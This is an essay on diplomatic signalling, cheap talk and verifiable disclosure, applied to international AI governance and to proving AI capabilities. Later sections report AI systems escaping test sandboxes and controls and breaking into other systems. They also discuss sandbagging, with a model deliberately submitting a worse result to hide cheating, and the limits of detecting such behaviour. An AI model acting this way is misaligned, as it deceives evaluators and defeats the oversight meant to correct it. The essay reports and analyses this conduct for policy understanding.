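In one game, Susan and Roberto want to have dinner together. Each gets a payoff of 3 if they meet at the same good restaurant and 0 if they go to different ones. Susan tells Roberto which restaurant she is going to. If he believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too. She would not want him to believe her if she were going somewhere else.

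In a second game, a prisoner's dilemma, Susan and Roberto share a project. Each gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if neither does. If only one works hard, that person gets 5 and the other gets 8. Susan promises to work hard, but she wants Roberto to work hard whatever she plans to do. She also does better by slacking, even if he believes her. Roberto does better by slacking too, so her promise doesn't change what either of them does.

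A third game, the stag hunt, is harder to judge. Two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8.

| Promise | Self-committing? | Self-signalling? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm going to this restaurant" | Yes: going brings 3, and going elsewhere brings 0 | Yes |
| "I'll work hard" | No: working brings 7, and slacking brings 8 | No |
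| "I'll hunt stag" | Yes: stag brings 9, and rabbits bring 8 | No: a rabbit hunter gets 8 if the other hunts stag, and 7 otherwise |

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that talk cannot help the stag hunters, because each would promise to hunt the stag whatever they planned to do. Farrell and Rabin took this argument seriously but suspected that talk would help a good deal. They noted that antitrust law discourages competitors from discussing prices, which would be pointless if such talk had no effect, and that experiments generally support the assumption that it does. They also cited studies in which people playing a prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes behaved as though they wanted to cooperate if the other player did. Governments deciding whether to build a weapon face much larger stakes, so those studies are weak evidence about arms control.

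Agreements about AI can resemble any of the three games. Two militaries choosing a common radio code to warn each other about a malfunctioning drone are like Susan and Roberto at dinner. A promise not to develop a weapon resembles the shared project if each side would prefer to have the weapon whatever the other did, or the stag hunt if each would rather hold back as long as the other does. Talk may help in the stag hunt, but a government that has secretly decided to build the weapon would make the same promise.

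### How adversaries communicate in private

Diplomats often exchange threats and assurances in private, where voters cannot hear them. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, uses a $100 example to define a costless signal. A signal is costly if the sender pays $100 to send it. It is costless if sending it is free, even if the receiver reacts by taking $100 from the sender. The sender loses the same amount either way, so the fear of a bad reaction can make a costless message believable.

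One such reaction is disbelief in later disputes. The political scientist Anne Sartori modelled states that deal with each other repeatedly and do not believe a state they have recently caught bluffing. Suppose a bluff succeeds half the time, and a state that is caught loses 5 in future disputes. On an issue worth 3, the expected gain from bluffing is 1.5 and the expected loss is 2.5, so the state admits that it will not fight. On an issue worth 8, the expected gain is 4, so it bluffs.

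Trager (2016), in *The Diplomacy of War and Peace*, explains that states in Sartori's model fight over more issues when they have a reputation for honesty to protect, and that this makes war more likely overall under a wide range of assumptions. The reputation mechanism also depends on what states expect. In the model, a state that has lost its credibility regains it with time. If other states would believe it again only after it had carried out a threat, the mechanism would fail.

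Trager's own explanation relies on the rival's immediate response. In autumn 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany answered privately that it could not guarantee its neutrality. Germany staked little of its reputation on such a noncommittal reply, yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary. Trager argues that Germany had risked its relations with Russia by replying this way, and that Russia knew Germany would not have done so over something it cared little about.

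A demand carries information this way only if the risk of making it is neither too small nor too large. Suppose a concession is worth 10 to a state that is ready to fight for it and 4 to one that is bluffing. If the rival refuses, it also arms itself or finds new allies, which means a loss of 6 for either state. Staying silent brings 0.

| Chance that the rival gives way | State ready to fight | Bluffing state | What a threat conveys |
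|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Expects 8.4, threatens | Expects 3, threatens | Nothing |
| 50% | Expects 2, threatens | Expects −1, stays silent | Readiness to fight |
| 20% | Expects −2.8, stays silent | Expects −4, stays silent | Neither state makes one |

These numbers are only an illustration. Trager's model has the same three outcomes, but in it the rival decides whether to give way after hearing the threat, whereas here the chance of its giving way is fixed. The bottom row is the most dangerous, because a state that is ready to fight may keep quiet and attack an unprepared rival. Some of these wars are avoidable, since the rival would have given way if it had known the state was ready to fight.

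The size of a demand can also be informative. Fearon's result that announcements change nothing comes from a model in which one side decides how much to take. *The Scope of Demands*, a chapter in Trager's 2017 book *Diplomacy*, reaches a different result by assuming that both sides gain something from a peaceful compromise. A state that demands everything risks losing a compromise it could have had, and it will take that risk only if it values the larger prize enough.

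In February 1991, for example, Iraq offered to leave Kuwait within 21 days. The United States insisted on seven, which would have forced the Iraqi army to abandon equipment. This demand made even the slower withdrawal less likely, so Iraq could infer that the United States would rather fight than accept it. Iraq had plenty of other evidence about American intentions, so the case is more useful for illustrating the inference than for judging how much Iraq learned from the demand.

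The political scientist Brian Rathbun questioned this explanation in Maddux, Hall and colleagues (2020), *Roundtable XI-16*, a set of reviews of Trager's book. He argued that a purely rational rival would answer an outrageous demand with one of its own, and that only anger or spite would make it break off talks. Trager replied that a state that will not comply may have sound reasons to look for allies or strike first. But he accepted that these signals depend on what each side expects the other to do, and that those expectations may come from culture or emotion.

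Shuhei Kurizaki, another political scientist, gave a different reason for making threats in private. A state that gives in to a public threat loses face, so it is more reluctant to do so. In Kurizaki's model, the target of a private threat can concede without humiliation, and it takes the threat seriously even though it is no more certain that the sender will act.

### What British diplomats believed

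Trager studied the Confidential Print, the papers that the British Foreign Office circulated to ministers and the monarch, to find out whether private talk changes minds in practice. *The Inference Dataset* (2017), an appendix to Trager's book, describes how he compiled British conclusions about the security plans of Austria-Hungary, France, Germany and Russia from 1855 to July 1914. Each entry pairs one conclusion with one reason for it. If British officials drew the same inference several times, Trager entered it once and recorded the number of repetitions.

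*The Diplomacy of War and Peace* reports that about half of the inferences came from diplomatic encounters. According to Sartori, who also contributed to the roundtable, a much smaller share came from military factors such as new weapons or the balance of power. The data also supported Trager's theoretical prediction that threats from weaker states are more informative because those states risk more by making them.

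The figure of one half measures how often officials cited diplomacy, not how often they were right. Sartori notes that officials also wrote to persuade colleagues and impress superiors, and that Foreign Office staff may have been more likely to write about diplomacy than about armies. Todd Hall, another contributor, adds that the great powers of the period shared an elaborate set of diplomatic conventions, which the Bolsheviks, for example, did not at first accept. The finding is good evidence that experienced officials pay attention to cheap talk, but it can't show that governments discussing AI would understand each other as well.

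### Can speakers become trapped by their own words?

Words that are easy to say may constrain the speaker later if other people quote them back. The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig called this rhetorical entrapment, and in *The Community Trap* (2001) he used it to explain why the European Union agreed to admit countries from Central and Eastern Europe. Some member states expected to lose money or influence. But the members had long described their union as a community for all of Europe's liberal democracies, and the candidates and their supporters held them to that description. Opponents could not openly refuse without appearing to abandon their own principles.

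If the argument is right, repeating a promise can gradually constrain a government, even if the first statement was cheap talk. Critics usually reply that a speaker can redefine the terms or leave the group. A government that has promised human control over its weapons could count a commander's approval of a target list hours before an attack as control. Snyder and Borghard found that leaders reinterpret threats in a similar way. A government that no longer cares what the group thinks can stop using the group's language.

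Entrapment should therefore work best when a government wants to remain in good standing and its promise has an agreed meaning. Repeated votes in the UN General Assembly may put some pressure on such governments, but they put much less on a military power willing to stand alone.

### Where talk can help with AI

Talk is most useful when a misunderstanding would hurt both sides, such as when one side might mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose an army loses control of an AI-guided drone that is heading for a neighbour's border. If the army tells the neighbour where the drone is and how to disable it, the neighbour can reasonably believe the warning, because an attacker would not want to help the neighbour stop the drone. If the army says only afterwards that the crossing was an accident, the claim is less believable, because an attacker would offer the same excuse. An incident channel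 between the United States and China would therefore be more valuable for prompt warnings than for later explanations.

Talk is least useful when one side would gain by deceiving the other, as a government secretly building a powerful system would. Fear of losing credibility may not stop it from lying if it expects to gain more from one successful deception than from being believed in the future.

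The same two governments may therefore have good reason to believe each other about accidents but little reason to believe each other about secret programmes. Many statements fall between pure talk and proof. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes messages that nobody can check and disclosures that nobody can fake as the two ends of a continuum. A government that reports when and where a system failed, and which software version it was running, gives its rival more to check than one that reports "an anomaly", and takes a greater risk if the account is false.

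## How can an observer tell a deliberate signal from a routine statement?

On 26 September 2026, China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to President Trump's adoption of the term "super intelligence" for AI, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The ministry could have said this regardless of what it thought of the term. Governments make such statements every day, and an observer has to find the few that reveal what a government intends.

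### Signals and indices

Jervis distinguished signals from indices, using "signal" more narrowly than later writers. In his sense, a signal gets its meaning from a shared understanding, as a diplomatic phrase does, so a deceiver can use it too. An index is evidence that observers think a state probably could not fake. If a ministry announces that it is building a small research computer, the announcement is a signal, and the site's electricity use is an index of the computer's real size. A costly signal has features of both, because the sender chooses to send it but a dishonest sender would struggle to do so.

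An index works only while observers trust it, and that trust gives a deceiver a reason to tamper with it. In 1944 German intelligence used radio traffic to judge where Allied forces were gathering. The Allies broadcast fake traffic for an invented army group in south-east England, which encouraged German commanders to expect a landing near Calais. Similarly, an AI laboratory that knows its rivals count its chip purchases and job advertisements could buy chips through intermediaries or advertise for staff it does not need.

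A government can also suppress indices. In August 2026, before Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, Beijing tightened its control over what officials, academics and financial institutions said in public. Intelligence Online's *Le PCC musèle ses troupes pour aveugler les Américains* (2026) says the purpose was to leave Washington without clues. A Chinese academic's offhand remark is useful to a foreign analyst partly because no official has approved it. Once officials control such remarks, the analyst mostly learns what Beijing is willing to let foreigners hear.

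Observers can protect an index by not revealing that they rely on it. They can also compare several indices that would be expensive to fake together, such as a site's electricity use, cooling equipment and chip deliveries.

### How far a statement should change an observer's mind

The value of any statement or act as evidence depends on how much likelier it is to come from a sincere sender than from an insincere one. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio. The observer then updates the odds that the sender is sincere:

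new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A likelihood ratio of 1 does not change the observer's odds. Even a credible signal rarely gives the observer certainty. Yoder writes that it lets receivers tell the types of sender apart "at least probabilistically".

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a government sincerely means to keep humans in control of its weapons. Among 100 such governments, 30 would be sincere and 70 would not. Suppose also that 90% of the sincere governments and 80% of the insincere ones make a public statement in favour of human control. Only 60% of the sincere ones and 10% of the insincere ones do something more demanding, such as admitting inspectors.

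| What the government does | Sincere governments (of 30) | Insincere governments (of 70) | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the statement | 27 | 56 | 1.13 | 33% |
| Does not make the statement | 3 | 14 | 0.50 | 18% |
| Admits inspectors | 18 | 7 | 6.00 | 72% |
| Does not admit inspectors | 12 | 63 | 0.44 | 16% |

The statement raises the observer's belief that the government is sincere by only 3 points, while admitting inspectors raises it by 42. Even when the government admits inspectors, it is insincere in more than a quarter of cases.

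The absence of a routine statement can be more informative than its presence. Nearly every government makes the statement, so an observer learns little from hearing it, but its omission lowers the chance of sincerity from 30% to 18%. Analysts of official texts therefore have good reason to notice when a familiar phrase disappears.

Manipulation makes an index less informative. Insincere governments may learn to control what inspectors see, and the share of them that admits inspectors may then rise from 10% to 40%. In that case, by the same arithmetic, admitting inspectors raises the observer's belief that a government is sincere only to 39%.

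Repetition can also mislead. Ten independent statements, each with a ratio of 1.13, would raise belief from 30% to about 58%. But if ten officials are reading from the same instructions, the observer has heard only one statement, and belief should rise only to about 33%.

Nobody has reliable figures for most of these probabilities. An analyst can count how often governments that broke similar promises in the past had made the same statement, but there are usually few cases. Writing the estimates down is still useful because it shows where analysts disagree. For example, two analysts may agree about how a sincere government would behave but disagree about how easily an insincere one could copy that behavior.

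### Questions an analyst can ask

Each of the following questions helps an analyst estimate the likelihood ratio.

| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Who spoke, and with what authority? | A minister who can give orders has more to lose by speaking loosely than a commentator does. |
| Is the wording new? | Sincere and insincere governments both repeat standard phrases, but somebody has to decide to change one. |
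| Who is the audience? | A statement may serve a purpose at home that has nothing to do with the rival. |
| What would a breach cost? | The ratio rises only if a dishonest sender expects to pay more or gain less. |
| Did budgets or deployments follow? | A government finds it harder to fake spending and orders than words. |
| Would it have happened anyway? | If so, both types would have done it, and the ratio is close to 1. |

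Asking the last question would have prevented a common misreading in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow the development of new models, a policy known as "pacing the frontier". He also called for tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on Chinese "distillation", training one model on another's outputs. China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and the state newspaper *Global Times* called it a "Cold War script". Some observers wrongly concluded from these reactions that China had rejected all cooperation on AI safety.

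In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026), Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang found that official Chinese attacks on Amodei's essay dealt overwhelmingly with what he said about China and barely touched on the proposal to slow down. A Chinese government that was open to a slowdown would very probably have denounced the essay too, so the denunciation is weak evidence of the government's view of a slowdown.

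The events of that summer support their reading. In June and July, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had said publicly that safety might require slowing down. Chinese media reported some of these statements, but they prompted no official response. The comparison is imperfect because Amodei's essay was also a more detailed plan from a more prominent critic of Beijing. Some influential members of China's AI policy community told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly worried about frontier AI and interested in pacing. Most of the wider community was sceptical of pacing, but scepticism leaves more room for negotiation than outright rejection would.

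### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). In it, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations, and that risks to human survival might even emerge.

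According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post also mentions a more cautious reading, that the essay expresses the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

**Authority.** The warning is hard to dismiss because the editors of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, are unlikely to have printed such a sentence by accident. But the byline gives no office or title, and nothing in the essay commits a ministry to act. On 27 November, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) repeated the warning word for word on the journal's website. The editors evidently still stood by it, but they reprinted the essay's whole discussion of the challenges of governing AI, so the repetition does not show that they wanted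 to draw attention to this warning in particular. Because the text is a copy, an analyst shouldn't count it as a second piece of evidence.

**New wording.** In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". Chinese regulators had already considered a loss of control, as Reuters explained in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A safety framework issued in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China did not rule out that future AI would copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. An expanded version in September 2025 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website later referred to risks to "human survival and development".

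Regulators had already described this danger, but as one that future systems might pose. Qing Yuan wrote that today's leading models already show signs of it, and did so in the Party's main theoretical publication rather than on a regulator's website. The translation also matters, because "intelligence explosion" usually means that AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, but jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers understand the phrase as a looser "intelligence burst". On that reading, Qing Yuan may not have been endorsing the theory that Western readers would recognise.

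*Qiushi*'s warning looks more unusual beside an essay that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published two months earlier, on 13 September. Chen described six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. He put the danger to social stability from deepfakes and influence operations first, followed by cyber threats. According to *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026), the essay did not mention human extinction. An observer could infer much less from *Qiushi*'s warning if every Chinese official writing about AI risk mentioned human survival.

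The essay appeared in Chinese in *Qiushi*, a journal written largely for Party members, which suggests that it was meant mainly to guide them, not to reassure Washington. Foreigners also read the journal, as its editors know. The issue came out three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, but the date is weak evidence of a message to the United States, because the essay is largely a commentary on Xi's July speech and would have been timely without the meeting.

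The warning also supports an argument that Beijing would want to make even if it did not fear extinction. Qing Yuan uses it to argue that no country can manage AI alone, then criticises unnamed countries for export controls and for forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. The essay praises the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body that China promoted and based in Shanghai. An insincere government would therefore have a motive to publish the same warning, which lowers the likelihood ratio.

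Qing Yuan's essay makes no commitment that could be breached, so there is no penalty for a breach. It calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control, but sets no deadline or budget and does not ask anyone to slow down. For international cooperation, it recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

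China's rules for AI agents, which are systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision, are better evidence that its regulators take loss of control seriously. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator and other authorities issued guidelines requiring developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk and state that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Compliance costs developers money. But the guidelines came six months before the essay, so they are not a result of it, and a government worried mainly about unrest or data theft might also have issued them.

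An observer can ask whether a statement would have appeared anyway. *Qiushi* would probably have published something about Xi's speech whatever its editors thought about extinction. The essay's call for human control closely follows that speech. Its warning about survival is more informative because the editors could have left it out without anyone noticing.

How much the essay should change an observer's mind depends on the question. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that Party leaders regard loss of control as a serious danger. If such leaders would allow this sentence to appear 40% of the time, and less worried leaders 20% of the time, the ratio of 2 raises the observer's estimate to 46%. Now suppose the observer also thinks there is a 30% chance that China would accept costly limits on its own AI companies. A government that wanted other countries to bear the costs might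 publish the sentence almost as readily as one willing to accept limits, perhaps 35% of the time compared with 40%, and the estimate would rise to only 33%.

Even if Sheehan's description of the language is correct, it doesn't imply that China is ready to restrain its own companies. Stronger evidence would be money for testing dangerous capabilities, or a decision to block a leading Chinese model because it failed a safety test.

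### How people read signals in practice

The likelihood-ratio test describes how an observer should reason, but several studies suggest that people often reason differently. In the experiments reported in Quek's *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), senders used costly signals broadly as theory predicts, but receivers did not draw the predicted conclusions from them. A government may therefore send a costly signal that its rival barely notices, then mistake the lack of response for hostility.

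*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), by Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon, reports a survey experiment on 89 current and former members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Both tied hands and sunk costs made these politicians think that a country was more determined, and the public reacted the same way. However, the politicians differed considerably in how much they believed the signals. Their general attitudes to foreign policy explained these differences, but their military and political experience did not. A state therefore can't assume that an experienced leader will read its signal correctly. The study tested signals of resolve, so it is weaker evidence of how such leaders would read a promise of restraint.

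*The Price of Peace*, published in 2020 by Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun, describes two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals of reassurance had less effect on hawks, who tend to favour force and distrust adversaries, than on doves, who needed the least reassurance. The signals therefore pushed the two groups' opinions further apart.

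Likelihood ratios show how this can happen. Suppose a dove thinks a rival is 60% likely to be sincere and a hawk thinks it is 20% likely. The rival then admits inspectors.

| | Before | After, if both use a ratio of 4 | After, if the hawk suspects a trick and uses 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 60% | 86% | 86% |
| Hawk | 20% | 50% | 23% |
| Gap | 40 points | 36 points | 63 points |

If a hawk and another observer agree about what it means for a rival to admit inspectors, the act brings their opinions slightly closer. If the hawk believes that a dishonest rival would admit inspectors almost as readily as an honest one, the same act drives their opinions further apart. That belief can be rational, because some rivals do fake such gestures, but it becomes a problem when the hawk adopts it to protect an existing opinion. A government trying to reassure the United States about AI should therefore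 ask which act its most suspicious American observers would accept as hard to fake.

Receivers also differ in which evidence they look at. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) compares British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War with American assessments of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Using about 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, she found that leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid information, such as impressions from personal meetings, and sometimes ignored costly signals. Intelligence services focused on the adversary's military inventory, which they had the staff and habits to track.

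Both approaches can go wrong with AI. A leader may put too much trust in a counterpart's private assurance after a friendly summit. An intelligence service may count chips and data centres accurately without learning how its rival plans to use them. Software could make the second problem worse. In Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, Yarhi-Milo warns that "simplified models of reality" can direct attention to indicators that make sense within a dataset but mislead outside it. A system trained on decades of missile counts would have little basis for recognising a new kind of concession.

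### Several audiences and unintended signals

A government usually speaks to several audiences at once, and a message meant for one can mislead another. Even a single adversary may need two messages. Yoder explains that a threat works only if the sender also promises not to punish the adversary for complying, since otherwise the adversary gains nothing by complying. A government may also be stubborn about one dispute while trying to show that its wider aims are peaceful, so an observer who asks only whether it is "hostile" will find the evidence contradictory.

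Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that in September 2026 Beijing warned that AI threatened China's political, economic and social stability, while dismissing American calls to slow down. The two positions are compatible if Beijing fears what AI could do to Chinese society and also suspects that the United States wants to keep its lead. An analyst who assumes that one statement is sincere and the other is propaganda will miss this possibility.

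Domestic politics could make such statements harder to interpret over the coming year, because an official who sounds tough on American AI companies may be seeking promotion. In the Carnegie Endowment's *The Spring and Autumn of Chinese Politics* (2026), Damien Ma describes a "campaign season" within the Communist Party before a major political transition in 2027, and expects domestic concerns to influence Beijing's behaviour more than usual.

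Some signals are unintended. In his September essay, Chen, a Chinese security minister, cited Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible threats to China's critical information infrastructure. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from general release and presented this as caution, but Chen took it as evidence of danger from the United States.

The behavior of Chinese models can also be an unintended signal. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the restrictions of a test environment run by the UK's AI Security Institute. A foreign observer might take this as evidence of how capable Chinese models are, or of how poorly their developers control them. The incident reveals almost nothing about Beijing's intentions, because it could have happened whether the Chinese government wanted strict controls or none.

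### When a machine takes the action

Automation makes an act harder to interpret because a machine may do something that no official chose. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a neighbour is planning an attack, and one of the neighbour's aircraft crosses the border. With a human pilot, a crossing would happen 50% of the time if the neighbour were hostile and 5% of the time if it were peaceful. If a machine flies the aircraft instead, malfunctions add 20 percentage points to both figures.

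| Who controls the aircraft | Chance of crossing if hostile | Chance of crossing if peaceful | Chance that the neighbour is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human pilot | 50% | 5% | 71% |
| A machine | 70% | 25% | 41% |

The same event is much weaker evidence of hostile intent when a machine is in control. The resulting doubt benefits both peaceful neighbours and attackers, and the observer may wait too long to respond to a real attack.

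However, Just Security describes research suggesting that national security experts in a crisis may be less forgiving of errors such as accidentally shooting down an aircraft when an AI-directed system makes them than when a human does. If they retaliate, it may be to punish the rival for letting a machine make a lethal decision. On this view, delegating the decision is a deliberate act even if the resulting deaths are not, so a government that blames its software is also admitting that it chose to use it.

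In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg ran war games in which an adversary shot down either a crewed aircraft or a drone. Players responded less aggressively to the loss of the drone. This may help contain a crisis, but it also makes drones a weaker signal of resolve. A government that sends pilots into disputed airspace risks their lives, so its rival can infer that the dispute matters to it. A government that plans to back down would be more willing to risk a drone, because it could lose only equipment.

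Responsibility is harder to assign as AI systems become more complicated, because designers, operators and regulators all influence what a system does, and there may be results that none of them intended. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped their controls broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could investigate the intrusion as a security failure. If the agents had entered a rival government's military network, that government would have had to decide, perhaps within hours, whether it was facing an accident, a company's carelessness or an attack by the United States.

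Just Security recommends that governments tell allies and adversaries how they divide work between people and machines. A rival that knows a patrol drone chooses its own route but needs human permission to fire can draw different conclusions from a wrong turn than from a missile launch. But the explanation is cheap talk, and a government planning an attack it could later blame on software would want rivals to believe that its drones often stray off course. The explanation is more useful if the government also agrees in advance to hand over a drone's command records soon after an incident, in a form that would be difficult to alter in that time.

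## How can a state or firm prove what its AI can do?

A firm can prove that its AI has an ability by letting others check what the AI produces. If it claims that a model can find security flaws in a web browser, it can give the browser's maker a previously unknown flaw and the code that exploits it. The maker can test the claim by running the code, because whether the code works doesn't depend on the firm's motives. Economists call this verifiable disclosure.

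The receiver of a costly signal has to infer the sender's type from what the sender was willing to give up. Verifiable disclosure lets the receiver examine the fact itself, so it doesn't matter what the sender gave up. The sender cannot show evidence it lacks, but it can still choose what to leave out.

### What silence tells a rival

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers that withholding information may gain the sender nothing. Suppose AI developers' scores on a trustworthy test are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score, can prove it for free and wants customers to think it is high. If every developer stays silent, customers assume the average, 50, so every developer with more than 50 publishes. The silent ones now have between 0 and 50, so customers assume 25. Those with more than 25 then publish too, which lowers the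 assumption to 12.5, and so on. This process, called unravelling, ends with customers knowing every score.

Unravelling requires that the sender loses nothing by providing proof, that everyone knows it has that proof, and that it wants to look strong. Secrecy often has uses besides hiding weakness. For example, publishing a score may require a developer to reveal methods that competitors can copy. If that loss is equivalent to *c* points, a developer with a score of *t* gets *t* − *c* by publishing. If all developers below *t* stay silent, customers assume that a silent one has a score of *t*/2. A developer therefore does equally well by publishing or staying silent when *t* = 2*c*.

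| Cost of publishing | Who stays silent | Score that customers assume for a silent developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only a developer with 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Those below 20 | 10 |
| 30 | Those below 60 | 30 |
| 50 or more | Everyone | 50 |

In the bottom row customers learn nothing from silence, because even the best developer prefers to keep its secrets.

Customers also learn less from a developer's silence if some developers are unable to publish their results. Suppose publishing is free, but a quarter of developers cannot publish because a government customer has classified their tests. Developers that score below 33 can then hide among them, and customers assume that a silent developer scores 33. Military secrecy makes silence even harder to interpret, since a state that says nothing about a weapon may have no weapon or a very good one.

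Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, noted in *AI #162* that OpenAI had used an unreleased model to solve three more of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Anthropic had so far chosen not to demonstrate unreleased models this way. By the unravelling argument, its models were probably worse at mathematics, and Mowshowitz called the subject a relative weak point for the company. But a company that sells mainly to programmers might choose not to compete over Erdős problems even if it could.

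### Which evidence is hardest to fake?

The table ranks five kinds of evidence about AI, starting with the easiest to fake.

| Evidence | What a dishonest sender would have to do | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| A company's claim | Write a false sentence | Everything |
| A benchmark that the company runs itself | Invent results, train on the answers or report only the tests that went well | Whether anyone else would get the same score |
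| A score that an outside tester verifies | Deceive or corrupt the tester | How much the test setup helped |
| Public release | Fool customers who try the model on their own work | What the company's unreleased models can do |
| A machine-checked proof | Exploit an error in the checking program | How often the model fails |

R&D World's *Mythos leads 17 of 18 published comparisons* (2026) summarises a typical set of self-run benchmarks. Anthropic tested its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release in April 2026. The model beat the best listed competitor in 17 of 18 tests, by a median of 13.1 points where it led. Self-run tests can also contain honest mistakes. Anthropic admitted in the model's *System Card* (2026) that graders had marked some correct solutions wrong on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the challenges that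 Anthropic used, in each of ten trials, and Anthropic concluded that Cybench was now too easy to be informative.

Outside verification can show that a company didn't invent its score, but readers still need to know how the test was run. In November 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%. The higher score proves that Astra can solve the tasks with suitable help, but the lower one is fairer for comparing it with models that took the standard test. Such gaps are common, which is why Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) makes separate forecasts for models with ordinary and with optimised tools and prompts.

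A company can prove what its AI can do by releasing it to the public, because users will test it on tasks the company didn't choose. The company can prepare a model for a known benchmark, but not for every customer's accounts, code and legal documents. Release also helps competitors more than any other form of proof, since they can study the model and train their own on its answers.

A machine-checked proof requires the least trust. A mathematician or an AI writes the argument in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks every step. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported the next month that about 45% of the papers came with checkable proof code. A reader who distrusts OpenAI can run that code and then confirm that the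 formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. Somebody has to read the arguments in the other papers to check them. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error.

Even a perfect proof is evidence of only one success. Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that it had made progress on roughly 9% of them. The proof checker Lean cannot confirm how many problems the model was given or whether a person helped. A rival government that wants to know what the model could do in a cyberattack learns less from a theorem than from using the model for a few weeks.

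### Why nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability

One success proves that a model can do something, but a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompt or stopped too early. Outside testers found that an early version of Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, a task they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a simulation of the kind of systems that run industrial equipment. Anthropic described these results as a lower bound because the model was still improving when it reached the testers' limit on how much text it could process.

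Repeated failures are still evidence that a model lacks an ability if the testers can assume that the model and its owner are trying to pass. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that each test would reveal the ability 30% of the time if the model has it. The middle column below gives the observer's estimate after a run of failures. The last column adds a 20% chance that a capable model would fail every test on purpose.

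| Failed tests | Chance of the ability if the model always tries | Chance if it may be hiding the ability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 25% |
| 10 | 3% | 18% |
| 20 | Less than 0.1% | 17% |

More testing helps little in the last column, because a model that is hiding its ability will fail the twentieth test just as it failed the first. A single success would raise either estimate to 100%.

Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. A model's owner might do it to escape regulation or avoid alarming a rival, and a model might do it to avoid new restrictions on itself. Anthropic looked for sandbagging by the model in 1,000 transcripts of Mythos Preview's dangerous-capability tests. Another Claude model graded the transcripts, and a researcher read the 20 that it flagged. One contained such behaviour. The model had found the answers to a prediction task, considered submitting a nearly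 perfect result, and submitted a less accurate one that would look less suspicious. Its stated aim was to hide cheating, so the case is weak evidence of an attempt to seem less able. The check could also have missed underperformance that left no signs in the transcripts.

Testers can reduce the uncertainty by switching off a model's safeguards, or by retraining it for the task to see how well it can do. Both require the owner's cooperation. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post about one of Anthropic's earlier models, suggested that the UK's AI Security Institute had received only shallow access, and warned that users with more time might find dangerous abilities the institute had missed.

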